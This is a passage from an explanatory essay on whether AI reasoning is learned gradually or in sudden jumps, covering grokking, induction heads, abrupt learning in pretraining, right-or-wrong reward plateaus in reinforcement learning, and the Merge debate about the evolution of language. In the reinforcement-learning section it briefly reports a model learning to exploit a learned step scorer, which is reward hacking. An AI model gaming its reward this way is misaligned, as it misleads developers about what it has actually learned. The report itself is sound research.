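| Train on at least 60% of pairs, not 30% | No delay | Nanda and colleagues |
| Use modulus 401 instead of 113 | No delay | Nanda and colleagues |
| Use modulus 53 with the same weight decay | Never generalises | Nanda and colleagues |
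| Use weaker weight decay | Longer delay | Nanda and colleagues |
| Scale down the network's output | Delay shrinks, then vanishes | Kumar and colleagues |
| Code each number as 14 binary digits | No delay | Prieto and colleagues |
| Remove the gradient along the weights | 100% on test pairs within 400 steps | Prieto and colleagues |

The modulus matters because the compact rule overtakes memorisation when there are many pairs to memorise. Thirty per cent of the table is about 840 pairs for modulus 53 and about 48,000 for modulus 401.

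Grokking can also occur without a compact algorithm. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced it in tasks involving images, language and molecules. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it even in linear regression, which has no circuits to form. A late rise in test accuracy is therefore poor evidence by itself that a model has learned a general procedure.

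Learning can be abrupt even without the delay. When Nanda and colleagues trained a network on five-digit addition with new problems at every step, it had nothing to memorise. Its training and test losses fell together, but in abrupt drops, as it learned to produce one digit of the answer after another. Grokking thus combines a mechanism that may develop quickly with a memorised solution that keeps this development from showing in the training loss.

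This gives some support to the case for a general core. A compact method can displace many memorised answers late in training, and the training loss may not show it. But the method's compactness does not determine how late it arrives, and how abruptly the test score rises depends on what else the network could learn. Varma and colleagues say that their explanation requires that there be no circuits between the memorising and general ones. They expect language models to contain many kinds of circuit, which vary widely in efficiency and learning speed. Many methods do more than recall an answer but work for only one type of problem or one field. A network that learned these first would improve on unseen problems well before it had a general core.

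### Two-step reasoning

Inferring new facts from known ones is closer to general reasoning than modular addition is. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer transformer on invented facts about 2,000 entities and on conclusions that combine two facts. For example, a model that has learned "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" should be able to complete "Barack's wife was born in" without writing out the intermediate step.

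The network fitted its training data in about 14,000 steps, but by then it had never got more than 9.2% of the unseen conclusions right. It became nearly perfect on these after training for roughly 50 times as long. The lower layers looked up the first fact, and the upper layers gradually learned to look up the second.

The delay depended on the ratio of conclusions to basic facts in the training data. At a ratio of 7.2, memorising everything requires storing roughly 310,000 items, whereas the two-step circuit needs at most about 80,000, because it keeps one copy of the facts in the lower layers and another in the upper ones. At a ratio of 18, memorising would require about 720,000 items, and the network answered 96.7% of the unseen conclusions correctly before it had finished fitting the training set. Adding entities without changing the ratio had little effect on the relative delay.

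*Grokking in the Wild* (2025) applied the same idea to questions based on Wikipedia, adding synthetic data to raise the ratio. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) found that the data required grew exponentially with the number of reasoning steps, although a curriculum reduced the amount needed.

Wang and colleagues' network learned a less general rule than its test score suggested. Even after two million training steps, it never learned to combine facts it had seen only on their own, because its upper layers had no copy of them. The same kind of network succeeded when the task was to compare two entities, so the failure depends on how the circuit stores facts. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) adds that, on familiar kinds of data, ungrokked networks already used the same reasoning path as grokked ones. It describes grokking as fitting memorised facts into an existing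 reasoning structure.

### Delays in large-scale pretraining

Large language models usually see most of their training text about once, so they have less opportunity to memorise a fixed set before they generalise. In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for delays between memorisation and generalisation in ten evenly spaced checkpoints of OLMoE, a language model with seven billion weights. They counted a training text as memorised once the model's loss on it was low and stayed low, which can happen before the model has trained on that text. They then matched groups of texts to similar benchmark questions.

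Accuracy on the matched questions jumped after the loss on the texts had levelled off, and the delay was longer for texts that the model had memorised later. This study differs from the small experiments in method as well as scale. Li and colleagues grouped the questions by when the model's answers became reliably correct, so some of the jump comes from the grouping itself, and ten checkpoints are too few to show how fast each change was.

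Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, studied grammar using pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. They found delayed generalisation in all five grammatical phenomena they examined, with the delay defined by the model's exposure to the short phrases that contain each contrast.

In OLMoE, the delays started at different times for different kinds of data. Performance on mathematics and programming, for instance, improved only after the model had memorised many more examples than it needed for common-sense questions. Li and colleagues found no single point at which the model had memorised most of its training data and then improved on most test questions together. If a general core had arrived by grokking during that run, one would expect such a broad improvement.

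## Abrupt and gradual learning inside language models

Language models go through one abrupt and broad improvement early in pretraining, when they learn to continue patterns from earlier in the text. Most of the evidence suggests that this improvement comes from induction heads, the best-studied general-purpose circuit in these models. Their algorithm is compact: if B followed A earlier in the text, they predict B after the next A. This works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in the training data.

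### How two attention heads copy a pattern

Suppose a text in which each name is one token mentions "Petra Kovalenko" and later repeats "Petra". In an early layer, an attention head called a previous-token head copies information from each token to the next position, so the position of "Kovalenko" also records that "Petra" came before it. At the second "Petra", a head in a later layer, called an induction head, uses that record to find "Kovalenko" and raises the probability that it comes next.

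The induction head needs the earlier head because attention compares the current token with what each earlier position contains. Without the copied record, the position of "Kovalenko" would contain no information about what preceded it. A standard one-layer transformer therefore can't form the circuit.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied 34 transformers during training, the largest with 13 billion weights. It measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. This difference was below 0.15 until the models had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. By 5 billion tokens it was about 0.4, and it stayed there for the rest of training. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token a probability about 1.5 times as high at position 500 as at position 50. For the large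 models, this rise took perhaps 1–2% of training.

Induction heads formed in the same window, and the overall loss curve had a visible bump there. One-layer models had neither the bump nor much in-context learning. In a passage from *Harry Potter*, the change made a model better at completing "The Dursleys", which appears several times, but worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" twice before.

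To test whether induction heads caused the improvement, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that attention could use the preceding token without a previous-token head. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier in training. Removing induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of their in-context learning. The evidence for large models is mainly correlational, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that the mechanism becomes more complex as models gain layers. Some induction heads in the 13-billion-weight model also matched words with their translations, so the circuit may support looser analogies as well as exact copying.

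### What speeds the circuit up or holds it back

Supplying parts of this circuit can make it form smoothly rather than abruptly. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* also used this technique to explain why some training data delay the jump. Increasing the number of different characters the network had to recognise delayed the jump because the part of the circuit that finds the matching example took longer to learn. Increasing the number of possible labels delayed it because the part that copies the answer took longer.

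In ordinary training, the timing of induction head formation may be fairly predictable. *Predicting the Formation of Induction Heads* found that a simple equation using only the batch size and the length of the texts predicts when the heads form. It also found that their formation depends strongly on how often and how reliably pairs of tokens repeat.

Learning a cruder strategy can prepare a network to learn a general algorithm. Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, trained a two-layer attention network, followed by a classifier, to assign an item one of 32 labels after seeing eight labelled examples. The network first slowly learned to guess among the labels present in the examples, which raised accuracy from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8. Accuracy then jumped as an induction head formed. The head's attention patterns appeared only at the jump.

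Reddy removed the slow phase by using only eight labels and including all of them in every set of examples, so the networks could gain nothing by ruling out absent labels. Only two of six networks then learned the full solution, and the other four settled on a worse one. In his simplified model, the slow phase trains the final classifier, which makes the loss much steeper for the two attention layers. Crude guessing is therefore an intermediate step toward copying, although the two look nothing alike.

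In another task, the cruder strategy seems to hinder learning of the better one. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained transformers on sequences of two or three symbols in which each symbol depends on the one before, with a different rule for each sequence. The models first gave all symbols equal probability, then learned to count how often each symbol had appeared. Finally, they switched abruptly to counting which symbol tends to follow which.

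Suppose that in a sequence of As and Bs, A follows A 90% of the time and A follows B 60% of the time. Predicting the two letters with equal probability gives a loss of 0.69, using counts of single letters gives 0.41, and using counts of pairs gives 0.37. Single-letter counts therefore provide almost nine-tenths of the improvement that pair counts do, so counting pairs adds little. When Edelman and colleagues changed the training sequences so that single-letter counts were useless, the models learned to count pairs sooner, even when tested on the original kind of sequence.

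So a partial solution can speed up or slow down the learning of a general mechanism. It probably helps when it trains a component that the final mechanism needs, as in Reddy's classifier, and hinders when it lowers the loss without training such a component. The existence of useful approximations to a general core is therefore not enough to show that the core would form gradually.

### Grammar appears inside the model first

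In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) found two linked jumps in BERT, a language model that learns to fill in hidden words. Some of BERT's attention heads specialise in grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its object. The researchers measured how often the best head for each relation attended most strongly to the correct word.

In all three training runs, this score rose abruptly at the start of a steep fall in the loss, between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. The score then levelled off while the loss kept falling. The model's ability to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones began to improve sharply only after that. Both jumps remained when the researchers used graded measures, so right-or-wrong scoring did not cause them.

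Chen and colleagues then added a penalty for attention between grammatically related words. When the penalty lasted throughout training, the jump in grammatical ability did not occur. This is better evidence that the ability depends on such attention than the order of events alone, though the penalty could also interfere with other processes the model needs. Rewarding this kind of attention from the start helped the model early on but made it worse later.

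Brief suppression had the opposite effect. Models trained with the penalty for only the first 3,000 steps were better at step 100,000 than models trained normally, although the advantage faded with longer training. Chen and colleagues suggest that grammatical attention competes with another useful strategy, which the model learns earlier if the penalty suppresses grammatical attention. Lifting the penalty around step 6,000, just as the model was learning that other strategy, gave the worst results.

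In ordinary runs, the strength of this attention structure also didn't correlate with the model's final abilities. The model evidently needs some of the structure, but more of it doesn't make the model more capable.

### How many jumps make a smooth curve

In the earlier linear model, many separate steps merged into a smooth loss curve. Eric Michaud, Ziming Liu and colleagues proposed a similar explanation for language models. Their quantization model treats a language model's ability as a collection of separate skills, each either present or absent. Predicting text requires some skills far more often than others, and the language model learns them roughly in order of how often they are useful.

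Suppose that the k-th most common skill determines a share of tokens proportional to 1/k^1.5, and that learning it lowers the loss on those tokens from 4 to 1. The hundredth skill then lowers the average loss by only about 0.001. Once the model has learned the n most common skills, the remaining avoidable loss is close to 2.3/√n, which is 0.23 for 100 skills and 0.115 for 400. A graph of the loss would look like a smooth curve with steadily diminishing returns, even though each skill lowered the loss in a single jump.

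Predicting a token often takes several skills, so the loss on that token may fall in several steps at different times. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2026) introduces a method called POLCA to separate these steps. It breaks down the loss by example and by the direction in which the weights move.

A direction here is a fixed combination of changes to many weights. At intervals during training, the method looks for directions in which the loss curves most sharply, since these are likely to matter to what the model is learning. For each example x and direction b, it then estimates how much the movement between two checkpoints changed the loss:

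change in loss ≈ (slope of x's loss along b) × (distance moved along b) + a correction for curvature.

If the slope is −5 and the weights move 0.02 along b, that movement lowers the example's loss by about 0.1. Adding up these changes gives a curve for each pair of example and direction. A clustering program then groups examples whose curves have similar shapes, without any information about which skills the examples require.

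The researchers first tried this on a transformer with 9 million weights that learned to add three-digit numbers. In 907 + 526, for instance, the tens digit of the answer is 3 because the units column carries a 1. They checked whether the program would discover carrying, and whether there was a breakthrough on any group of examples after step 1,000, by which time the average loss had flattened.

| How the loss was divided | Highest share of carries in any group | Groups with a late breakthrough |
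|---|---|---|
| By example only | 51% | 0% |
| By example and individual weight | 79% | 2% |
| By example and direction (POLCA) | 97% | 36% |

They then trained a model with 40 million weights on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group of tokens with a simple grammatical description. For example, one group contained commas after a parenthetical phrase, and another contained noun phrases that rename the noun before them. For several groups, the loss fell suddenly along a direction while the total loss changed smoothly.

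These findings support the quantization model's central idea, but they don't show that all learning happens in jumps. The test for a breakthrough finds the point where a curve bends most sharply. Every curve has such a point, so the percentages in the table show when the bends came, not how abrupt they were. For each direction, Kangaslahti and colleagues also discarded the tokens whose loss rose along it, which were about half of all the tokens. A sharp fall along one direction can coincide with a rise along another, in which case the model has not suddenly become better at predicting that token.

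### The same skill at different times

If a language model learns skills in jumps, the timing of each jump may depend on chance. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, using Pythia, a family of open language models. They used five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, and ten training runs per size, each starting from different random weights.

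One task was to continue a repeated string of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned it, but all ten runs at each of the two largest sizes did. Models of the same size learned it at widely different points in training, though larger models learned it earlier on average. In one run of the largest model, according to *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), the probability of the correct answer stayed near zero for most of training and then rose to about 0.6 within a very short interval. Checkpoints were saved every 1,000 steps in a run of 143,000, so the change could still have taken hundreds of small steps.

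To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the first checkpoint that solved the task and imposed them on the checkpoint before it. This recovered most of the improvement. The earlier model could evidently already do the rest of the computation, but those components were not useful until it learned the last one, attending to the right tokens.

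They also trained small transformers to compute many three-bit parities at once, each from its own set of positions. The loss dropped abruptly as the model learned each parity, one at a time, and the order varied between runs. When they biased attention towards the correct positions, the plateaus disappeared and the model learned almost immediately. Adding attention heads helped more than enlarging the existing ones, probably because each head gives the model another chance to find the right pattern. That may be why larger models learn such skills earlier and more reliably.

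By contrast, the jump in grammatical attention came at nearly the same time in all of Chen and colleagues' runs, and induction heads formed in a similar window across many models. This is plausibly because these mechanisms improve predictions throughout ordinary text, so the gradient towards them is strong in every run. The gradient towards a narrow skill is weaker, so chance matters more. The average loss is also a poor guide to narrow skills, since Pythia models of the same size reached similar training losses but differed greatly in what they could do. Biderman and colleagues note that developers can forecast a run's final loss reasonably well, but that forecasting particular abilities is still difficult.

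### Many circuits or a hidden core?

These findings are consistent with two views. General ability may be the sum of many circuits, in which case it grows gradually even if each circuit forms abruptly. Or the general core may form in one of the jumps, which is hard to see in the average loss because few tokens depend on that core.

Olsson and colleagues say that even the emergence of arithmetic would be "microscopic on the loss curve". Suppose a general core matters for one token in 10,000 and raises the probability of the correct token there from 0.1 to 0.5. The average loss then falls by only 0.00016, which no one would notice. If the core matters for one token in 20, the loss falls by 0.08, which would be hard to miss.

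But a core that rarely improves predictions is also hard to learn by prediction. In the earlier product model, making the benefit 500 times rarer makes the slope 500 times weaker and the wait 500 times longer. Modern optimisers partly compensate for weak slopes, and the model may already have learned most of the parts from other tasks. Still, the more a core helps predict ordinary text, the more visible its arrival should be. A hidden core is most plausible if its parts are often useful but connecting them rarely is.

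Larger models can improve gradually on one task and abruptly on another. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues studied Pythia models with 1 to 12 billion weights. Accuracy on SciQ, which consists of multiple-choice science questions, improved steadily through most of training, while accuracy on TriviaQA, which consists of factual questions, rose suddenly. If a general core had caused the jump on TriviaQA, we would expect some sign of it on SciQ too.

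The evidence so far favours many circuits. Most of the jumps researchers have identified are in narrow skills, such as carrying a digit or placing a comma, and they happen at different times. Induction heads are the main exception, but they did not make the models general reasoners. However, the POLCA and seed experiments used models with at most 410 million weights, which were probably too weak at reasoning to contain a general core. These experiments can't rule out that one would form in a much larger model.

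Training a more capable model several times could help settle the question. Researchers could record when the model learns to solve unfamiliar problems in fields such as law, chemistry and logistics in each run. If these abilities depend on separate circuits, the timing of each should vary from run to run largely independently of the others. If they depend on one core, they should appear together within each run, perhaps at step 40,000 in one and step 90,000 in another.

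A shared prerequisite, such as an induction head, could also make abilities appear together. To check for a core, researchers could transfer the newly formed component into the checkpoint just before the jump, as Baherwani and colleagues did with attention patterns. If there is a core, the transfer should improve all three kinds of problem at once, and removing the component afterwards should damage all three. POLCA should also find examples from unrelated fields whose losses fall together along the same direction. If each transferred component helped in only one field, general ability would look much more like a sum of many circuits.

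## Reasoning learned from reward: long plateaus and sudden gains

When developers use reinforcement learning to teach a language model to reason, they often replace the graded score used in pretraining with a right-or-wrong one. This change is enough to produce long plateaus and sudden gains.

### Why a right-or-wrong reward starts slowly

For each problem, the model writes a group of attempts, and each attempt earns a reward of 1 if its answer is correct and 0 if not. GRPO, a widely used training method, then gives each attempt a credit:

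credit = (its reward − the group's average reward) / (the standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training makes attempts with positive credit more likely and those with negative credit less likely. If one of 16 attempts is correct, it gets a credit of 3.9 and each of the others gets −0.26. If all 16 are wrong, none is better than the average, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

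Suppose a solution needs five steps and the model gets each right with probability 0.2. All five are right in 0.2⁵ of attempts, or about 3 in 10,000, so only about one in 200 groups of 16 attempts contains a success. If the probability for each step is 0.5, about 3 in 100 attempts succeed, and about 40% of groups contain a success. Partial skill earns almost no reward, since a model that doubles its reliability on one step from 0.2 to 0.4 still fails more than 99.9% of the time.

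The success rate is a product of parts, like the one described earlier. A separate weight θ controls each of the five steps, and each step is correct with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). The slope of the average reward with respect to each weight is then p⁵(1 − p), which is tiny while p is small. If training follows this slope exactly, the success rate takes 1,128 units of time to climb from 0.03% to 10%, and only another 29 to reach 59%. If each correct step earns a fifth of a point instead, the same two climbs take 44 and 55 units, so partial credit removes the plateau without making the steps any easier.

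GRPO shortens the initial plateau because dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards gives rare successes extra weight. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives that, if the checker makes no errors, the success rate s grows at a rate proportional to s^1.5·(1 − s)^1.5. Starting from 3 in 10,000, s takes 106 units of time to reach 10% and 11 more to reach 90%. Starting from 3 in 100, s takes only 5 units to reach 10%, so there is hardly a plateau.

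*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, calls the all-or-nothing reward its most repeated failure and recommends continuous rewards wherever possible. Continuous rewards, however, require someone to decide what counts as partial success. *VeriGate* (2026) tested a learned model that scores each reasoning step. When those scores replaced the answer check, they rose quickly but the share of correct answers hardly changed, because the model being trained had learned to exploit the scorer. Using the scorer only when the answer check gave no signal worked better, although success on the hardest problems remained close to zero.

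### The dispute over DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) makes the best-known claim that reward alone produces new reasoning. The company trained R1-Zero from a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. The company rewarded only correct answers and a required format. R1-Zero's average accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

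During training, an intermediate version of the model wrote partway through a problem that it had reached an "aha moment", and then started the problem again. DeepSeek looked for this kind of behaviour by counting ten reflective words, such as "check" and "mistake", and their total rose gradually to between five and seven times its starting level. The word "wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, and attributes a jump in accuracy and answer length to that change. At least one sudden gain therefore came from a new setting, and the higher limit may also have contributed to the spike in "wait".

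Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave 500 competition problems to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero. They looked for self-checking in the answers, using a short list of phrases such as "double-check" and the judgement of another language model. The base model already produced self-checking in at least one of eight answers on a fair number of problems, and some of its answers contained "Aha" and "wait". R1-Zero produced self-checking more often, but for nearly half of the problems they compared, its answers with self-checking were no more accurate than those without.

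They also questioned whether the growing length of the answers was a sign of deeper reasoning, as many people had assumed. DeepSeek's version of GRPO divides the credit for an answer by the answer's length. A wrong answer of 10,000 tokens therefore gets a tenth of the penalty per token that a 1,000-token wrong answer gets, so training can favour long wrong answers over short ones.

DeepSeek measured how often reflective words appeared as training went on, while Liu and colleagues measured whether self-checking occurred at all before training. The two findings can both be right, and together they suggest that reward amplified a habit the model already had. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) also found self-reflection, though rarely, in a much smaller pretrained model.

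The word "wait" is also a poor measure of what reward training adds. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, examined 18 models trained by reinforcement learning from base models that hardly ever used the word. Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, yet "wait" stayed almost absent in 17 of the 18. The exception used it mostly to correct itself, so reward can occasionally bring out a habit that was very rare in the base model. In OLMo-3, whose developers released checkpoints from every stage, the word became common during a late phase of pretraining that included written-out reasoning. Reinforcement learning then raised its frequency from about 5 to a peak of 17 per thousand tokens.

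### Does reward only sharpen what is already there?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made a broader version of this objection in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models by pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Reward-trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models caught up or overtook them when k was large. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base models already contained all of the trained models' lines of reasoning.

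The credit formula gives a reason to expect this, because training can only reinforce successes that occur. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes the same point about standard training, but reports that arranging problems by difficulty can extend what a model is able to solve. To settle the question, researchers need problems that the base model almost never solves and probably hasn't seen.

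Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, built such problems from Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about sorting robots. Each robot carries a strip of coloured tape, and the player builds a machine that accepts or rejects the tape. The machine can only remove colours from the front of the tape, add them to the end, and choose a route by the colour at the front. The researchers invented a programming language for these machines and wrote new puzzles. In one family of puzzles, called HAS, the machine must accept every tape that contains a given pattern, such as green-green-red-blue-blue. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, solved none of the HAS puzzles in 128 attempts at each.

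They trained the model on 742 puzzles from this family, with 16 attempts per puzzle. Partial credit was the fraction of test tapes that a machine handled correctly.

| Training | Result on HAS puzzles |
|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong reward only | No progress |
| Partial credit only | Stalls after about 100 steps, with under 0.01% fully solved |
| Partial credit, then right-or-wrong reward | Under 1% solved for about 450 steps, then nearly 100% |
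| Basic puzzles, then pattern-matching puzzles, then HAS | Nearly all solved |
| Basic puzzles, then number-comparison puzzles, then HAS | Stuck at a low success rate |

Partial credit brought the model to a point where it occasionally produced complete solutions, which the stricter reward could then reinforce. Partial credit alone didn't teach the procedure. At 768 attempts per step, even a success rate of 0.01% gives one success about every 13 steps. Reward was therefore very rare during the plateau, which lasted more than a day on 16 high-end processors. Reusing earlier successes made the jump happen sooner but slowed the improvement after it.

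Sun and colleagues call the jump grokking, although their model, unlike the networks in the supervised experiments, had not first memorised the training puzzles. They saw the same pattern in a 14-billion-weight model from another family. They also saw it on another type of puzzle, but performance there collapsed with further training. On PREPEND, a harder type of puzzle, partial credit rose a little and then stalled, and the model never solved a puzzle.

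These results count against the strong view that reward can only sharpen existing abilities. They don't rule it out, because a model with an average success rate of about 0.02% could still fail all 128 attempts at each of 100 puzzles. But a procedure that appears so rarely has no practical use, and making it work nearly every time is more than people usually mean by sharpening.

To test transfer, Sun and colleagues used a different task, writing programs that predict where a bouncing object will be at a given time. The model solved almost none of the training problems for about 200 steps, then jumped to 70%. It then solved 50–75% of slightly harder problems, 15–50% of medium ones and under 10% of hard ones. It also solved 60–70% of problems that combined two features it had seen only separately, such as a moving container and gravity. It solved almost none of the special cases that called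 for a different approach, such as perfectly repeating paths. The base model could already solve some of the basic problems, so the experiment doesn't show how widely a procedure learned from scratch would transfer.

### Easier problems as stepping stones

Developers usually train on problems of mixed difficulty, and the easy ones can serve the same purpose as partial credit. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified transformer that can already perform each step and has to learn to chain steps together. With a right-or-wrong reward, the transformer can learn short chains from scratch, but beyond a critical length the slope is exponentially small.

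Training on a mixture of lengths avoids this problem. Suppose short problems have taught a model to get each step right 90% of the time. It will solve 35% of ten-step problems, which is enough to learn from, but only 0.5% of fifty-step problems. Huang and colleagues proved that progress is steady when each level of difficulty is only a modest multiple of the one before. When the levels are far apart, training reaches a plateau after each level and then jumps. When they trained models to multiply numbers of different lengths, a full range of lengths gave steady progress, while large gaps led to late jumps or plateaus that never ended.

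Performance on a single problem can also appear to jump. In *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tracked when each of 1,024 mathematics problems went from unsolved to solved over a few training steps. They measured how uncertain the model was about its next token in the first fifth of each failed answer, relative to the rest. This relative uncertainty was higher for problems the model was about to solve than for those that stayed unsolved. When the researchers used this signal to assign credit within groups in which every attempt failed, the model solved more competition problems within 256 attempts.

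However, many of these jumps may be due to chance. A problem counted as solved if any of 64 attempts succeeded, so a problem with a constant 1% success rate per attempt would count as solved 47% of the time. In one comparison, about 120 training problems went from unsolved to solved, while 116 went from solved to unsolved.

### Three stages in a grid

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) looked for stages in a much simpler setting. A simulated mouse moves around an 11-by-11 grid and earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. The reward is smaller the longer the mouse takes. The cheese is in the top-left corner in some episodes and can be anywhere in the others. The researchers tracked regret, the gap between the mouse's average reward and the best possible one. They also estimated the local learning coefficient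 (LLC), the measure described earlier of how precisely a network's weights are set, using regret in place of the loss.

| Stage | What the mouse does | Average LLC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random, wherever the cheese is | 28 |
| 2 | Heads for the corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 |
| 3 | Goes straight to the cheese | 329 |

Regret stayed nearly level within each stage and dropped between stages, and the LLC rose sharply at each drop. The averages come from 25 runs, for which the researchers chose the settings that most often produced all three stages. When the penalty for slowness was weaker and the cheese was in the corner less often, runs went directly from the first stage to the third. So training can reach the same final behaviour in one jump or two, depending on the reward and the mix of episodes.

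Elliott and colleagues had predicted this pattern by extending the theory of the ideal Bayesian learner to rewards. The rise in the LLC suggests that the weights also changed quickly at each transition, so this measure shows no sign of long hidden progress.

### Assembled or acquired at once?

Most reasoning learned from reward seems to be learned in parts, even when the score jumps. The model could learn the HAS puzzles only after it had practised on partial solutions or on puzzles with a similar structure. This practice would not have helped if the procedure had no parts that a model could learn separately. The bouncing-object model could also combine features it had learned one at a time. But Sun and colleagues tracked rewards rather than circuits, so the last part of the procedure may have formed quickly in the weights at the end of the plateau.

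The design of the reward strongly affects how long a plateau lasts, and sometimes whether the model learns at all. Other factors matter too, since partial credit failed on PREPEND, and the choice of preparatory puzzles determined whether the model mastered HAS or failed. For tasks such as scientific research, developers may also struggle to measure partial success in a way that a model can't exploit.

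A right-or-wrong reward is a poor way to build a general core from nothing, because it gives no signal until the whole core produces a correct answer. If a core did appear suddenly during such training, most of its parts would probably have come from pretraining or from easier problems. Reward would then add the last connection, or make the model reliably use a procedure it had used only occasionally, as in the parity experiment by Tsilivis and colleagues.

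## Whether human language evolved in one step or many

The idea that a compact core must arrive all at once predates the debate about AI. The linguist Noam Chomsky and the computer scientist Robert Berwick argue that human grammar rests on a single operation, so simple that nobody could have half of it. They conclude that this operation arose in one step, perhaps through one mutation. Critics have disputed nearly every part of this argument, and several of their objections would apply to any compact algorithm.

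### An operation that applies to its own output

Linguists call the operation Merge. It takes two items and forms the set that contains them:

Merge(α, β) = {α, β}

Sets have no order, so {the, apples} is the same as {apples, the}, and word order comes in only when someone pronounces the phrase. Leaving out tense and other details, the sentence "boys ate the apples" takes three applications:

1. {the, apples}
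2. {ate, {the, apples}}
3. {boys, {ate, {the, apples}}}

From the second step on, Merge applies to its own output. The rule doesn't limit how often this can happen, so there is no longest sentence.

All three steps join separate items, which linguists call external Merge. In internal Merge, one of the two items is already part of the other. *How Could Language Have Evolved?* (Bolhuis, Tattersall, Chomsky and Berwick, 2014) gives the example "guess what boys eat". Merging {boys, {eat, what}} with the "what" inside it gives {what, {boys, {eat, what}}}. Speakers normally pronounce only the first "what", but listeners still understand it as the thing eaten.

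According to Bolhuis and colleagues, language requires Merge, words or the concepts behind them, a link from sentence structure to thought, and a link to speech or sign. *Human language evolution* (2021) describes the "Merge-only" view that Merge was the only new function and the other capacities already existed.

This view resembles a proposal that Marc Hauser, Chomsky and Tecumseh Fitch made in 2002. They distinguished a broad language faculty, which includes everything language draws on, from a narrow one, which contains only what is special to language. They suggested that the narrow faculty consists only of recursion, roughly the ability to combine symbols into hierarchies. But they speculated that recursion first evolved for something else, perhaps navigation, number or social relationships. If so, language may have evolved more by connecting to an existing algorithm than by acquiring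 a new one.

### Why one step?

In *Why Only Us* (2016), Berwick and Chomsky write that there can be "no series of small steps that leads to infinite yield". Martins and Boeckx (2019) quote this passage to criticise it in *Language evolution and complexity considerations*, and note that the biologist Richard Dawkins has also called recursion all-or-nothing. Berwick and Chomsky propose that Merge came from a small rewiring of the brain, which Chomsky described to MIT News as "a very small change which had large effects".

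Bolhuis and colleagues also argue from dates. They say that people with modern anatomy appeared about 200,000 years ago, but that the earliest undisputed symbolic objects are pierced shell beads from about 100,000 years ago and engraved plaques from Blombos Cave in South Africa, from about 80,000 years ago. They treat such objects as the best available sign of language. They add that a child from any population can learn any language, so the capacity has probably changed little since it appeared. *A bounded hierarchy framework for the evolution of syntax* (2025) reports that supporters of Merge place its origin between 200,000 and 60,000 years ago, most likely around 80,000. On this account, there was little time for a long series of mutations.

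Language didn't need an infinite number of sentences to evolve, although no series of finite steps leads to an infinite number. A mind with 1,000 words that could apply Merge only twice per sentence could still form 499,500 pairs and about 499 million three-word structures. Most would be nonsense, but a tiny fraction of them would still be a great many useful messages. No brain has unlimited memory, so nobody has ever used an infinite number of sentences. The formal boundary between finite and infinite is sharp but makes little practical difference, as with a laptop that falls short of Turing-completeness because its memory is finite.

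### Grammars simpler than ours

The main rival view goes back to Steven Pinker and Paul Bloom, who argued in 1990 that natural selection built the language faculty as a set of traits adapted to one another. Pinker and Jackendoff defended this position in *The Faculty of Language* in 2005. They see language as an adaptation for communicating complex propositions, and they reject the claim that a partial version would have been useless. Chomsky had once compared language to wings, remarking that a rudimentary wing hinders more than it helps. Pinker and Jackendoff answer that biologists have found uses for the intermediate forms each time this argument has come up.

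Their main example for language is pidgins, makeshift languages that people develop when they share no language. Pidgins lack fixed word order, subordinate clauses, case endings and agreement between words, and may have no phrase structure. People can still communicate in them, though less reliably than in a full language. Jackendoff and the linguists Derek Bickerton and Talmy Givón have each suggested that modern language developed from earlier systems resembling pidgins.

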